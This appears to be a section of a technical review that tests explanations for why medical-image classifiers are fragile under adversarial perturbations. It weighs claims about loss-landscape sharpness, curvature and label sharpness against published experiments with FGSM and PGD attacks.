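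Researchers also disagree about what nonrobust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are really useful, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. In a tissue slide, the fine texture that makes a network easy to fool could similarly be part of what a pathologist looks for. Removing it would then reduce diagnostic accuracy, as adversarial training did on PathMNIST.

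### Small pictures and a single network

Mouton and colleagues shrank all their images from 64 × 64 to 32 × 32 pixels, which removed the finest detail. Their experiment shows that small medical images contain brittle patterns, but it can't show whether the fine textures of full-size scans add more.

The experiment also used only one network design, a 16-layer WideResNet. Mouton's group avoided pretraining because it would have added features from outside the medical data. Classifiers used in practice are usually pretrained, so they may also have nonrobust features learned from photographs. The group expects similar results for transformers and larger images but has not tested this. Raising the perturbation budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern, although the networks trained on relabelled images did slightly better on some datasets and clearly worse on others.

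## Does a sharp loss landscape explain the fragility?

Ma and colleagues argue that oversized networks are easy to fool because their excess capacity makes the loss climb steeply as the pixels change. Their evidence is a set of plots of the loss around a few images. But a steep loss is nearly the same thing as fragility, so it explains little unless something else accounts for the steepness. The plots also depend heavily on how confident the model is, and confidence need not affect how small a perturbation fools it.

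### How the group drew the surfaces

To draw the loss around an image x, Ma and colleagues chose two directions in which to change the pixels:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon_1\, g + \varepsilon_2\, g^{\perp}$$

Here g is the sign of the classifier's own loss gradient, and g⊥ is an adversarial direction computed on separately trained surrogate models. They raised ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255 and plotted the loss as a height above this square. They describe the surfaces as "extremely sharp" around medical images and flat around natural ones. The illustration has nine pictures, including both the images and their surfaces, so it covers only a handful of images. They report no average steepness for a test set.

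The method comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which used it to study an Inception v3 network trained to resist single-step attacks. The network's loss curved sharply near the images, and its gradient was larger on average than that of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10). Yet single-step perturbations of size 16/256 computed from its own gradient gave an error rate of only 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary network. Perturbations transferred from Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3%. The sharp surface was a sign of gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image does not point towards the nearest adversarial examples.

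*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found an extremely "spiky" loss surface around another defended model, which suggested that simple gradient attacks would miss adversarial examples. A surface can look sharp because it is steep, which helps an attacker, or because it is jagged, which hinders one. The medical models failed under ordinary gradient attacks with tiny perturbation budgets, so their loss surfaces probably look sharp because they are steep.

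### Most of each plot lies beyond the first mistake

Moving along the ε₁ axis is the same as running FGSM with a growing budget. At 1/255, FGSM had cut accuracy to about 1% on the retinal images, 2% on the X-rays and 30% on the skin images. The corner of the plot where ε₁ and ε₂ are both below 1/255 is a 64th of its area. For most medical images, nearly all of the surface therefore shows how wrong the model is after it has failed, with little detail on how small a perturbation makes it fail.

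Classifiers trained on photographs also fail at small perturbations. Benz's group tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 that kept only 11.4% of its initially correct answers under FGSM at 1/255. If the natural images in the plots went through a similar network, most of their flat surfaces probably also lie beyond the point where the network first misclassifies the image.

The number of classes affects the height of the loss surface at the point where a model's answer becomes wrong. A model is certainly right if it gives the true class a probability above one half, which means a loss below ln 2, or 0.69. With K classes, it is certainly wrong only if that probability is below 1/K, which means a loss above ln K. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so ln K is 6.9 and the answer can become wrong at any loss between 0.69 and 6.9. For example, a network that gives a husky a 45% probability of being a husky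 and a 50% probability of being a malamute is wrong, but its loss is only 0.8. A two-class model that gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.01% is also wrong, but its loss is 9.2, so its surface would be much higher.

### Why a steep loss is nearly the same as fragility

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by approximately the sum of each pixel change times the corresponding gradient:

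$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}$$

As with the linear scorer, the worst perturbation under an L∞ budget moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that every term adds to the loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_1$$

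The summed absolute gradient is the slope of the plotted surface along the ε₁ axis, at the corner where the unaltered image sits. In a two-class model, the answer changes when the loss reaches ln 2, so to the same approximation the robustness radius is

$$r(x) \approx \frac{\ln 2 - \ell(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_1}$$

For a given starting loss, a steep slope and a small adversarial radius are the same fact. Saying that medical models are fragile because their loss is steep is therefore true, but it only restates the fragility. The useful question is what made the loss steep.

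Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with several defences at different strengths. Whichever defence they used, the average size of the loss gradient predicted almost exactly the share of images whose label an attack could change. The gradient is therefore a good indicator of fragility, but it is unlikely to be a separate cause.

Wasserman calls the sharper loss landscapes "key" to the conclusion that medical models are more vulnerable, whereas Ma and colleagues use them to explain the vulnerability. The same few plots can't be independent evidence for both the vulnerability and its cause. One version of the preprint cites Mądry's group for the link between network size and steepness, and another cites a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

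### Two classifiers that fail at the same point

A steeper loss surface doesn't always mean a smaller radius. For example, suppose two binary classifiers, A and B, are attacked, and t is the distance moved along the attack direction. The margin m is the true class's score minus the other class's score, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). If A's margin is 2 − 4t and B's is 20 − 40t, both reach zero at t = 0.5, although B's falls ten times as fast.

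| Distance t | Margin of A | Loss of A | Margin of B | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.313 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 1.313 | −10 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2.127 | −20 | 20.0 |

Both classifiers give the right answer up to t = 0.5 and the wrong one beyond it, so they are equally easy to fool. But at t = 1, B's loss is 20 and A's is about 2.1, so B's loss curve would look much steeper. The only difference is that B's scores are ten times larger, which makes it far more confident in every answer.

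The slope at the unaltered image errs in the opposite direction, making B look safer than A. It is 0.48 for A but less than a ten-millionth for B, because B's loss is almost flat until the margin gets small. The formula above gives a radius of 1.2 for A and more than 8 million for B, when the correct radius for both is 0.5. An overconfident model can therefore look very safe on one measure of steepness and very fragile on another.

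Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same distinction, using "vulnerability" for the probability that a perturbation within the size limit changes the answer and "damage" for the average rise in the loss. They note that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the damage but not the decisions. Ma and colleagues plot damage, whereas the claim that smaller perturbations fool medical models is about vulnerability.

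Overconfidence plausibly explains some of the contrast. Under PGD, Finlayson's medical models were wrong with an average confidence of 100%. A network that spreads its probability over a thousand classes, many of them similar, may have smaller margins on both sides of its boundaries. But these are different networks from the ones in the plots, so their results can't show how much of the contrast comes from confidence.

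### Steep in the pixels or steep in the weights

Machine learning researchers also use "sharpness" for how much the loss rises when someone changes the weights and leaves the images alone. The two quantities look alike on paper:

$$\text{input sharpness} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\, w) - \ell(x;\, w)$$

$$\text{weight sharpness} = \max_{\lVert u\rVert\le\rho} L(w+u) - L(w)$$

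*Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024) studies weight sharpness in networks for medical images. It starts from the idea that a model performs better on new images if its loss is flat around its final weights, meaning that small changes to the weights barely change the average loss on the training images. This idea is about ordinary accuracy on new patients and doesn't directly address adversarial attacks.

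Ordinary training pushes the gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, so near a minimum the loss rises mostly because of curvature. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) gives the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of an exact minimum as about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Away from a minimum, the slope contributes too. Training doesn't directly push the gradient with respect to the pixels towards zero, so that gradient can still be large after the weights have settled.

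The two kinds of sharpness can move in opposite directions. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) proves the claim in its title for a simple linear classifier, and reports the same pattern for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The loss became sharper around the weights as the perturbations used in training grew from 0 to 16/255. Adversarial training makes models harder to fool, so weight sharpness is no evidence for or against the explanation that Ma and colleagues propose.

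### Curvature matters as well as slope

The slope at the image is only part of the story, because the loss can bend upwards as the attacker moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much this matters for a two-class model. They approximated the loss near an image by a slope plus a curve. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, let ‖g‖ be the Euclidean length of the gradient, and let ν be the largest curvature with respect to the pixels. The smallest perturbation that fools the model then has a Euclidean length of at least

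$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 0.5 and ‖g‖ = 1, this minimum is 0.5 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.25 when ν is 8 and 0.125 when ν is 48. The minimum can therefore differ fourfold between two models with the same slope and the same loss at an image. The formula is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the two directions were partly aligned, with a normalised overlap of 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

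The group then tested whether lower curvature causes robustness. They fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 passes through the data with a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short step, a method they called CURE. It involves no training on adversarial examples. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
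|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, clean images | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The robustness gain is unlikely to come from masked gradients, because the WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% against an attack that uses no gradients. The group changed the shape of the loss and robustness followed, which is much better evidence than a plot. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also links low curvature to robustness, and proposes penalising a bound on the whole network's curvature during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that penalising the slope alone works well on ImageNet only with smooth activation functions, which fits the idea that a small slope helps little if the loss bends sharply near the image.

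None of these experiments used medical images. The gap between a model's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD gives a rough idea of the loss's curvature, since FGSM's single step works well only if the loss is nearly linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this gap shrink when adversarial fine-tuning flattened the loss. At a perturbation size of 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD, while the fine-tuned one kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

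By this measure, the medical models don't stand out as a group. At 1/255, the skin model kept 30.0% under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD, a wider gap than the photograph ResNet-50's 11.4% and 0.5%. The gaps for the retina and X-ray models were under two points, but both models were already too close to zero under FGSM for a large gap to be possible. At 0.3/255, the X-ray model's gap was wider, with 16.3% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD.

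The curvature of the loss also depends on the model's confidence. In the example of the two classifiers, the margins are straight lines, but the loss is still curved, and at the boundary B's curvature is 100 times A's (400 versus 4). A comparison of curvature between medical and photograph models would need to account for differences in confidence.

### What else can steepen the loss

Image size is the best-documented cause of a steep loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained a network at each size. The networks had the same number of weights and similar designs, and the enlargement added no information to the pictures. The summed gradient still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, an eightfold rise between the smallest and largest pictures. The networks also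 became easier to fool as the pictures grew, although their accuracy on clean images did not depend on size.

This result strengthens the case that input size explains much of the gap between Joel's scans and 32 × 32 photographs. But input size cannot explain a difference between the medical images and the ImageNet photographs that Ma and colleagues used, because, as they point out, both are the same size.

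Long training may also explain the fragility, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it damaged robustness. In their experiments, the test loss began to rise after about 40 passes through the data, and the gradients grew on the test images while they shrank on the training images. Ma and colleagues trained for 300 passes.

Two versions of their preprint give weak evidence that the training run matters. Both describe a ResNet-50 trained on 53,219 chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung. In one version, the model trained for 200 passes over the data and kept 18.68% accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. In the other, it trained for 300 passes at a lower learning rate and kept 1.90%. PGD reduced the accuracy of both models to zero. The retina and skin results are identical in both versions despite the different training descriptions, so the number of passes may not be the reason for the change.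 Still, a fixed property of X-rays can't explain a tenfold difference under a single-step attack between models with the same task and network design.

### Measurements that would make the explanation informative

Repeating the plots with matched confidence would take little computation. Dividing all of a network's scores by a positive constant doesn't change its predicted classes, so researchers could scale each network until its average confidence matched its accuracy on clean images, then redraw the surfaces. If the medical surfaces became as flat as the photographic ones, the size of the scores would explain the original contrast. The plots also depend on the directions along which the loss is measured. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) draws its input loss landscapes along random noise, which barely changes the score of a fragile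 model, so its plots would not be comparable with those of Ma and colleagues.

A better measure for whole test sets is the radius estimated from DeepFool's linear approximation, which divides the margin by the margin's summed gradient. Multiplying all the scores by ten scales the margin and its summed gradient equally, so the estimate doesn't change. It correctly gives 0.5 for both classifiers A and B.

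More recent measurements on medical images still rely on the loss. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), Konz and Mazurowski used FGSM to attack models trained on medical and natural image datasets and recorded how much the test loss rose. Covering whole datasets of both kinds is a clear improvement on a few plots, but the rise in loss depends on confidence. A and B are equally fragile at every distance, yet B's loss has risen ten times as much as A's at t = 1, while A's has risen far more than B's at t = 0.25.

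Even the margin ratio would only confirm that medical models are fragile, because it is an estimate of the radius. To explain the fragility, researchers would have to change a suspected cause while keeping the images, training time and input size fixed. For example, they could train ResNet-50s of several widths on the same retinal photographs and on a two-class task with ordinary photographs. If the ratio fell as width grew on the retinal task but not on the other, and the radii under a strong attack fell with it, the results would support the explanation that excess capacity makes the loss steep and the steep loss makes the models fragile.

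## Are medical models fragile because their classes look alike?

Two chest X-rays with different diagnoses usually look more alike than photographs of a cat and a truck, so a smaller change might be enough to turn one into the other. In 2024, Konz and Mazurowski proposed a way to measure this similarity and offered it as a reason why medical models are easier to attack. Their data support the claim that medical classes are more alike. But even the closest images they found differ by about ten times the size of the perturbations that fool the models, so the similarity between classes does not by itself make the models fragile.

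### The closest pair of images

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski define label sharpness for datasets with two classes, labelled 0 and 1:

$$\hat{K}_F = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert_2}$$

Here x_j and x_k are two images, y_j and y_k are their labels, and the denominator is the Euclidean distance between the images. The numerator is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Label sharpness is therefore 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels, so it is 0.01 if those images are 100 apart and 0.02 if they are 50 apart.

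The estimate uses 1,000 images, half from each class, which gives 250,000 pairs with different labels. Photograph collections have many classes, so Konz and Mazurowski average the result over 25 random pairs of classes. They report typical values of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural ones. They find the difference reasonable, since a small tumour is enough to change a breast scan's label from healthy to cancer.

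A single pair of images determines a dataset's label sharpness. If one image in a near-duplicate pair is mislabelled, and that pair is ten times closer than any other pair with different labels, label sharpness rises tenfold, although most images are as far from the other class as before. Labelling rules can also affect label sharpness. In the breast and brain MRI datasets, a slice counts as healthy if it is at least five slices away from any slice with a tumour, so one patient's scan can supply both labels. A cutoff of two slices would allow slices with different labels to be more alike, which could raise label sharpness without any change in the disease.

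Other measures of separation use all the images. One is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn the images of one class into those of the other. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes theoretical results in which robustness improves as the distance between classes grows. These results support the idea that similar classes make models more fragile, but they concern whole distributions, not the closest pair of images.

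### From label sharpness to the robustness radius

Konz and Mazurowski prove a lower bound on the expected robustness radius, the average radius over images. The bound is proportional to 1/K_F, where K_F is the true label sharpness rather than its sample estimate, so doubling K_F halves the guaranteed minimum average radius.

The first step comes from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). Let K_f be the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its outputs change as the image changes, and let M be the true class's lead over the runner-up. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ changes the list of outputs by at most K_f‖δ‖₂, and the gap between any two outputs by at most √2 times that. The answer therefore can't change as long as

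$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,K_f}$$

With a lead of 1 and a constant of 0.01, no perturbation shorter than about 71 can change the answer.

The second step replaces K_f with K_F. Konz and Mazurowski assume that the network labels every training image correctly. As the training set grows, a new image's nearest neighbour in it gets closer, so the network's output on the new image should be close to that neighbour's label. They conclude that the network's steepness eventually matches that of the labels.

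The theorem gives only a lower bound on the radius, so it can't show that medical models are fragile. If it guarantees a radius of 1/255 for one model and 2.5/255 for another, both could still have an actual radius of 4/255. Showing that sharp labels force a small radius would require an upper bound.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves an upper limit on how robust any classifier can be. It assumes that a smooth function generates the images from random numbers, and L is the maximum steepness of that function. With at least five equally common classes, a perturbation smaller than 2L can change any classifier's output on more than 80% of images. The limit gets tighter as the number of classes grows, so it is weaker for a two-class diagnosis. It depends on how the images vary, not on the distance between the closest images with different labels.

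The proof has a second gap, between its two steps. The first step depends on the network's steepness over every possible input, including perturbed images. The second step covers only real images, and Konz and Mazurowski note in a footnote that their smoothness assumptions exclude adversarial ones. A network's output may change gradually from one real X-ray to another but abruptly in a direction in which no two X-rays differ, and an attacker can perturb an image in that direction.

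The theorem's "sufficiently large training set" is also far from practical. The average distance from a new image to its nearest training image shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images and d is the dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its images vary. For the chest X-rays, Konz and Mazurowski estimate d at about 15 to 17. With d = 15, raising N from 500 to 1,750, the range in their main experiments, reduces the average distance by only 8%. Halving it would take about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as many images.

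They also measure the radius in the L∞ norm, while the bound from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* uses the Euclidean norm. Dividing that bound by √n, where n is the number of pixel values, gives a smaller bound that is valid for the L∞ norm.

### Seven medical and four natural datasets

The experiment covers more datasets than Ma's or Joel's, and it controls more of the conditions for a fair comparison. Konz and Mazurowski used seven radiology tasks:

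- tumours in brain MRI
- cancer in breast MRI
- cancer risk in prostate MRI
- bleeding in brain CT
- fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays
- abnormalities in bone and joint X-rays
- osteoarthritis in knee X-rays

The natural datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, with two randomly chosen classes per run and five runs for each setting. Every image was 224 × 224 pixels. Each training set had between 500 and 1,750 images, and each test set had 750, with equal numbers from both classes.

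They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 until each fitted its training set, then attacked them with FGSM at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They measured how much the attack raised the average test loss, rather than robustness radii, and calculated the correlation between this increase and label sharpness. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, 0 means none, and a negative value means one quantity tends to fall as the other rises.

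Using FGSM and loss, they found that medical models were typically more vulnerable, in agreement with Ma and colleagues. Across all datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.77. The appendix gives separate figures for each group of datasets:

| Datasets | Budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 1/255 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
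| All eleven | 8/255 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Seven medical | 1/255 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Seven medical | 8/255 | 0.31 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Four natural | 1/255 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Four natural | 8/255 | −0.58 | −0.47 | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.66 |

Among the natural datasets, all 24 correlations are negative, so models trained on sharper labels tended to lose less under attack. Among the medical datasets, the relation is fairly consistent for the VGG networks but weak or absent for ResNet-34, where the correlation is 0.01 at 2/255.

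The positive correlation across all eleven datasets could come from any difference between the medical datasets and the photographs. In a mixed group of adults and children, height and vocabulary are correlated because adults are taller and know more words, even if taller adults know no more words than shorter ones. Similarly, the medical datasets have both sharper labels and larger increases in loss. They also differ from the photographs in colour, contrast and task difficulty, and the pooled correlation can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of label sharpness.

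The correlations come from only eleven datasets. Label sharpness is a property of the dataset, so training on six sizes of the same dataset does not give six independent measurements. With all eleven datasets pooled, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and 8 of the 24 pooled values do. The threshold is about 0.75 for the group of seven datasets and about 0.95 for the group of four, and no correlation within either group reaches it.

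The negative values for natural datasets are therefore weak evidence against the explanation. The sharpness figures are also averages over 25 class pairs, while the attacks used only five, and this mismatch may have hidden a real relation. But if those values are discounted, the case for label sharpness depends almost entirely on the contrast between medical and natural datasets, which is what it is supposed to explain.

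### Loss increases and lost accuracy

The loss increases are very large for some networks. In the charts for perturbations of 2/255, the scale runs to 40 for ResNet-18 but only to 12.5 for ResNet-34 on the same datasets. A rise of 40 mostly reflects how confident the model is in its mistake, not how small a perturbation caused it.

The medical models probably had poorly calibrated confidence before the attack. ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 chest X-rays had a test loss of 1.35 on unperturbed images, about twice the 0.69 it would get by always giving both answers a probability of 50%. The corresponding loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.53. With 9,250 training images, the six networks had losses of 0.60 to 0.77 on the X-rays and 0.08 to 0.18 on CIFAR-10. The medical models had therefore learned their task much less well than the natural-image models, despite having the same number of training images.

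Konz and Mazurowski report accuracy, which is easier to interpret, for ResNet-18 models trained on 1,750 images from each medical dataset. Accuracy ranged from 62.27% to 100% before the attack. FGSM at 2/255 cut it to between 0% and 2.67% for six of the seven models. The seventh model's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.73%, or 373 of 750 test images correct. Since the classes were balanced, a model that gave every image the same answer would score about 50%, so the attack may have worked on only one class.

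These results show that most of the medical models were very fragile, but they can't be used to rank the models because six scores are almost zero, even though the datasets differ in label sharpness. The appendix also plots the drop in accuracy for all eleven datasets at each budget, but the correlation tables cover only the loss. The share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack would be a fairer measure than either.

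FGSM may also have missed smaller perturbations that PGD would find, which affects the comparison if the loss curves more sharply around one kind of image than the other.

### How far apart are the closest images?

The reported label sharpness of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical images means that the closest images with different labels are 4,000 apart. For natural images, the value is 1 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a distance of 10,000.

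These distances are impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the scale the paper describes. On that scale, the maximum distance between two colour images with 150,528 values each is √150,528, or about 388. With values from 0 to 255, the maximum is about 98,900, well above both reported distances.

A second check also points to the 0-to-255 scale. The study's code repository, *intrinsic-properties* (Konz and Mazurowski), includes an example that compares two CIFAR-10 classes at 32 × 32 pixels on a 0-to-1 scale. It gives a label sharpness of 0.106, so the closest pair is about 9.4 apart. Enlarging each picture sevenfold in both directions multiplies that distance by roughly seven, to about 66, which lowers the label sharpness to 0.015. That is about 150 times the published typical value for natural datasets. On the 0-to-255 scale, it becomes about 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, reasonably close to the published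 value.

On that scale, a change of one grey level to every value has a length of at most 388. This is about a tenth of the distance between the closest medical images from different classes, and about a twenty-fifth of that distance for natural images. The medical images are closer to the other class, but the distance between even the closest pair is much larger than the length of a perturbation that flips nearly all of a medical model's answers.

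By the same calculation, two images that are 4,000 apart must differ by at least 4,000/388, or 10.3 grey levels, in at least one value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 5 grey levels therefore can't produce the same altered image from sample images of both classes. So a classifier could in principle label the whole sample correctly at a perturbation radius of at least 5/255.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes this argument for photographs and digits. It measures the largest pixel difference between each image and its nearest neighbour from another class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. In all four, the smallest difference is more than twice the usual perturbation budget, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those images. Measuring full medical datasets the same way would be easy and more informative than converting from Euclidean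 distance.

The conversion is limited because it uses typical values and only 1,000 images per dataset. Konz and Mazurowski found that the estimate settled at that sample size, but a larger sample could still contain closer pairs. If the classes overlap and the intrinsic dimension is 15, a hundred times as many images would nearly halve the distance between the closest pair, to about 2,200, which would still allow a radius of about 2.8/255. A robust classifier for the sampled images might also be hard to learn or do badly on new patients.

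### Are the networks as steep as the labels?

We can also use the distances to test the theorem numerically. Suppose a two-class model gives an X-ray a disease score of 1, and its score never changes faster than the label sharpness of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The model's answer changes when the score falls to 0.5, which takes a perturbation of length at least 0.5/(2.5 × 10⁻⁴) = 2,000, or at least 5.2 grey levels per value. For natural images, the corresponding minimum is 12.9 grey levels.

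In practice, a single FGSM step of two grey levels made six of the seven ResNet-18 models misclassify almost every image. The step's length is at most 776, so for an image with a score of 1, the network must have been at least two and a half times as steep as the theorem assumes. Under the theorem, even an image with a score of 0.7 should still have been classified correctly after the step. The gap in the proof is that the networks are less smooth around perturbed images than the labels are between real ones.

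The sizes of the two effects don't match either. Even if the radius followed label sharpness exactly, a 2.5-fold difference in sharpness would explain only a 2.5-fold difference in radius, not the eightfold difference between Ma's figures of 1/255 and 8/255.

### Grey scans and colour photographs

Part of the 2.5-fold difference may come from how the files store colour. Copying a grey scan into three identical channels adds no information, but it triples the summed squared difference between two scans. The distance between them therefore grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, and label sharpness falls by the same factor.

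Konz and Mazurowski advise users of their code to compare datasets only at the same resolution, channel count and brightness range, but their paper's main figures use each dataset's original channel count. If all the medical images had one channel, converting them to three would lower their typical label sharpness from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The three colour photograph datasets would not change, so the gap between medical images and photographs would shrink from 2.5-fold to roughly 1.4-fold. An appendix chart that gives every image three channels fits this estimate, since its scale ends at 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

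According to the paper, such conversions multiply the label sharpness of every dataset by the same constant. This is at least approximately right for changes in resolution, but it can't be right for channel count when some images are already in colour. The conversion may preserve the order of the datasets, but it changes the size of the difference between them.

### Skin images and relabelled scans

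Konz and Mazurowski also tested a skin lesion dataset, where the task was to recognise ordinary moles. The images are colour photographs, but doctors take them in a standardised way, as they do scans. The dataset's label sharpness was about 1 × 10⁻⁴, at the upper end of the natural datasets and below every radiology dataset. Under attack, the loss of some networks increased by an amount between those of the radiology and natural models, while for others the increase was close to that of the natural models.

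This mildly supports the explanation, since a medical dataset with less similar classes also gave less fragile models. It fits the relative resistance of Ma's skin model to FGSM. But skin images are in colour, unlike the scans, so their lower label sharpness may partly result from the number of channels. The result also counts against treating medical images as a single category, because by label sharpness the skin dataset belongs with the photographs.

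Comparing different labels on the same images gives a cleaner test. In their code, Konz and Mazurowski extend label sharpness to several classes by counting any two different labels as a difference of 1. Splitting a diagnosis into subtypes can then raise label sharpness but not lower it, because more pairs of images have different labels. Dong's skin classifiers became much easier to fool when the same images were divided into more classes, as label sharpness would predict. But having more classes also gives an untargeted attacker more wrong answers to choose from, so the result doesn't show that label sharpness is the cause.

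Label sharpness also can't explain differences in robustness between models trained on the same images and labels. Mouton and colleagues made their small medical models far more robust through adversarial training without changing any labels, though this doesn't rule out that label sharpness affects ordinary training.

### Evidence that the likeness is the cause

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski write that it is hard to say definitively whether label sharpness causes the differences they see in how well medical and natural models perform on new images, and that other factors may contribute. They are less careful about attacks, writing on the paper's conference poster that higher label sharpness makes models "more susceptible to adversarial attack". Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison in 2025 or 2026 with a stronger attack or measured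 radii. Mouton's 2026 experiments do not measure label sharpness.

Konz and Mazurowski have already built most of a suitable test. They trained the six networks on two tasks using the same set of brain CT scans. The first task was to detect any kind of bleeding, and the second was to detect only epidural bleeding, which is between the skull and the brain's outer covering. Label sharpness was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the first task and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for the second. As they had predicted, accuracy was higher on the second task (80% to 85%) than on the first (73% to 76%). They also say that every network had a lower loss on the second task, but their table shows a higher one for VGG-16 (0.62 against 0.50) and VGG-19 (0.90 against 0.51).

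They did not report attacks on these twelve models. If the radius is inversely proportional to label sharpness, it should be about 45% larger for epidural bleeding than for "any bleeding". Running PGD at several budgets below 1/255 would test this prediction, provided the comparison uses images that both models classify correctly and with about equal confidence.
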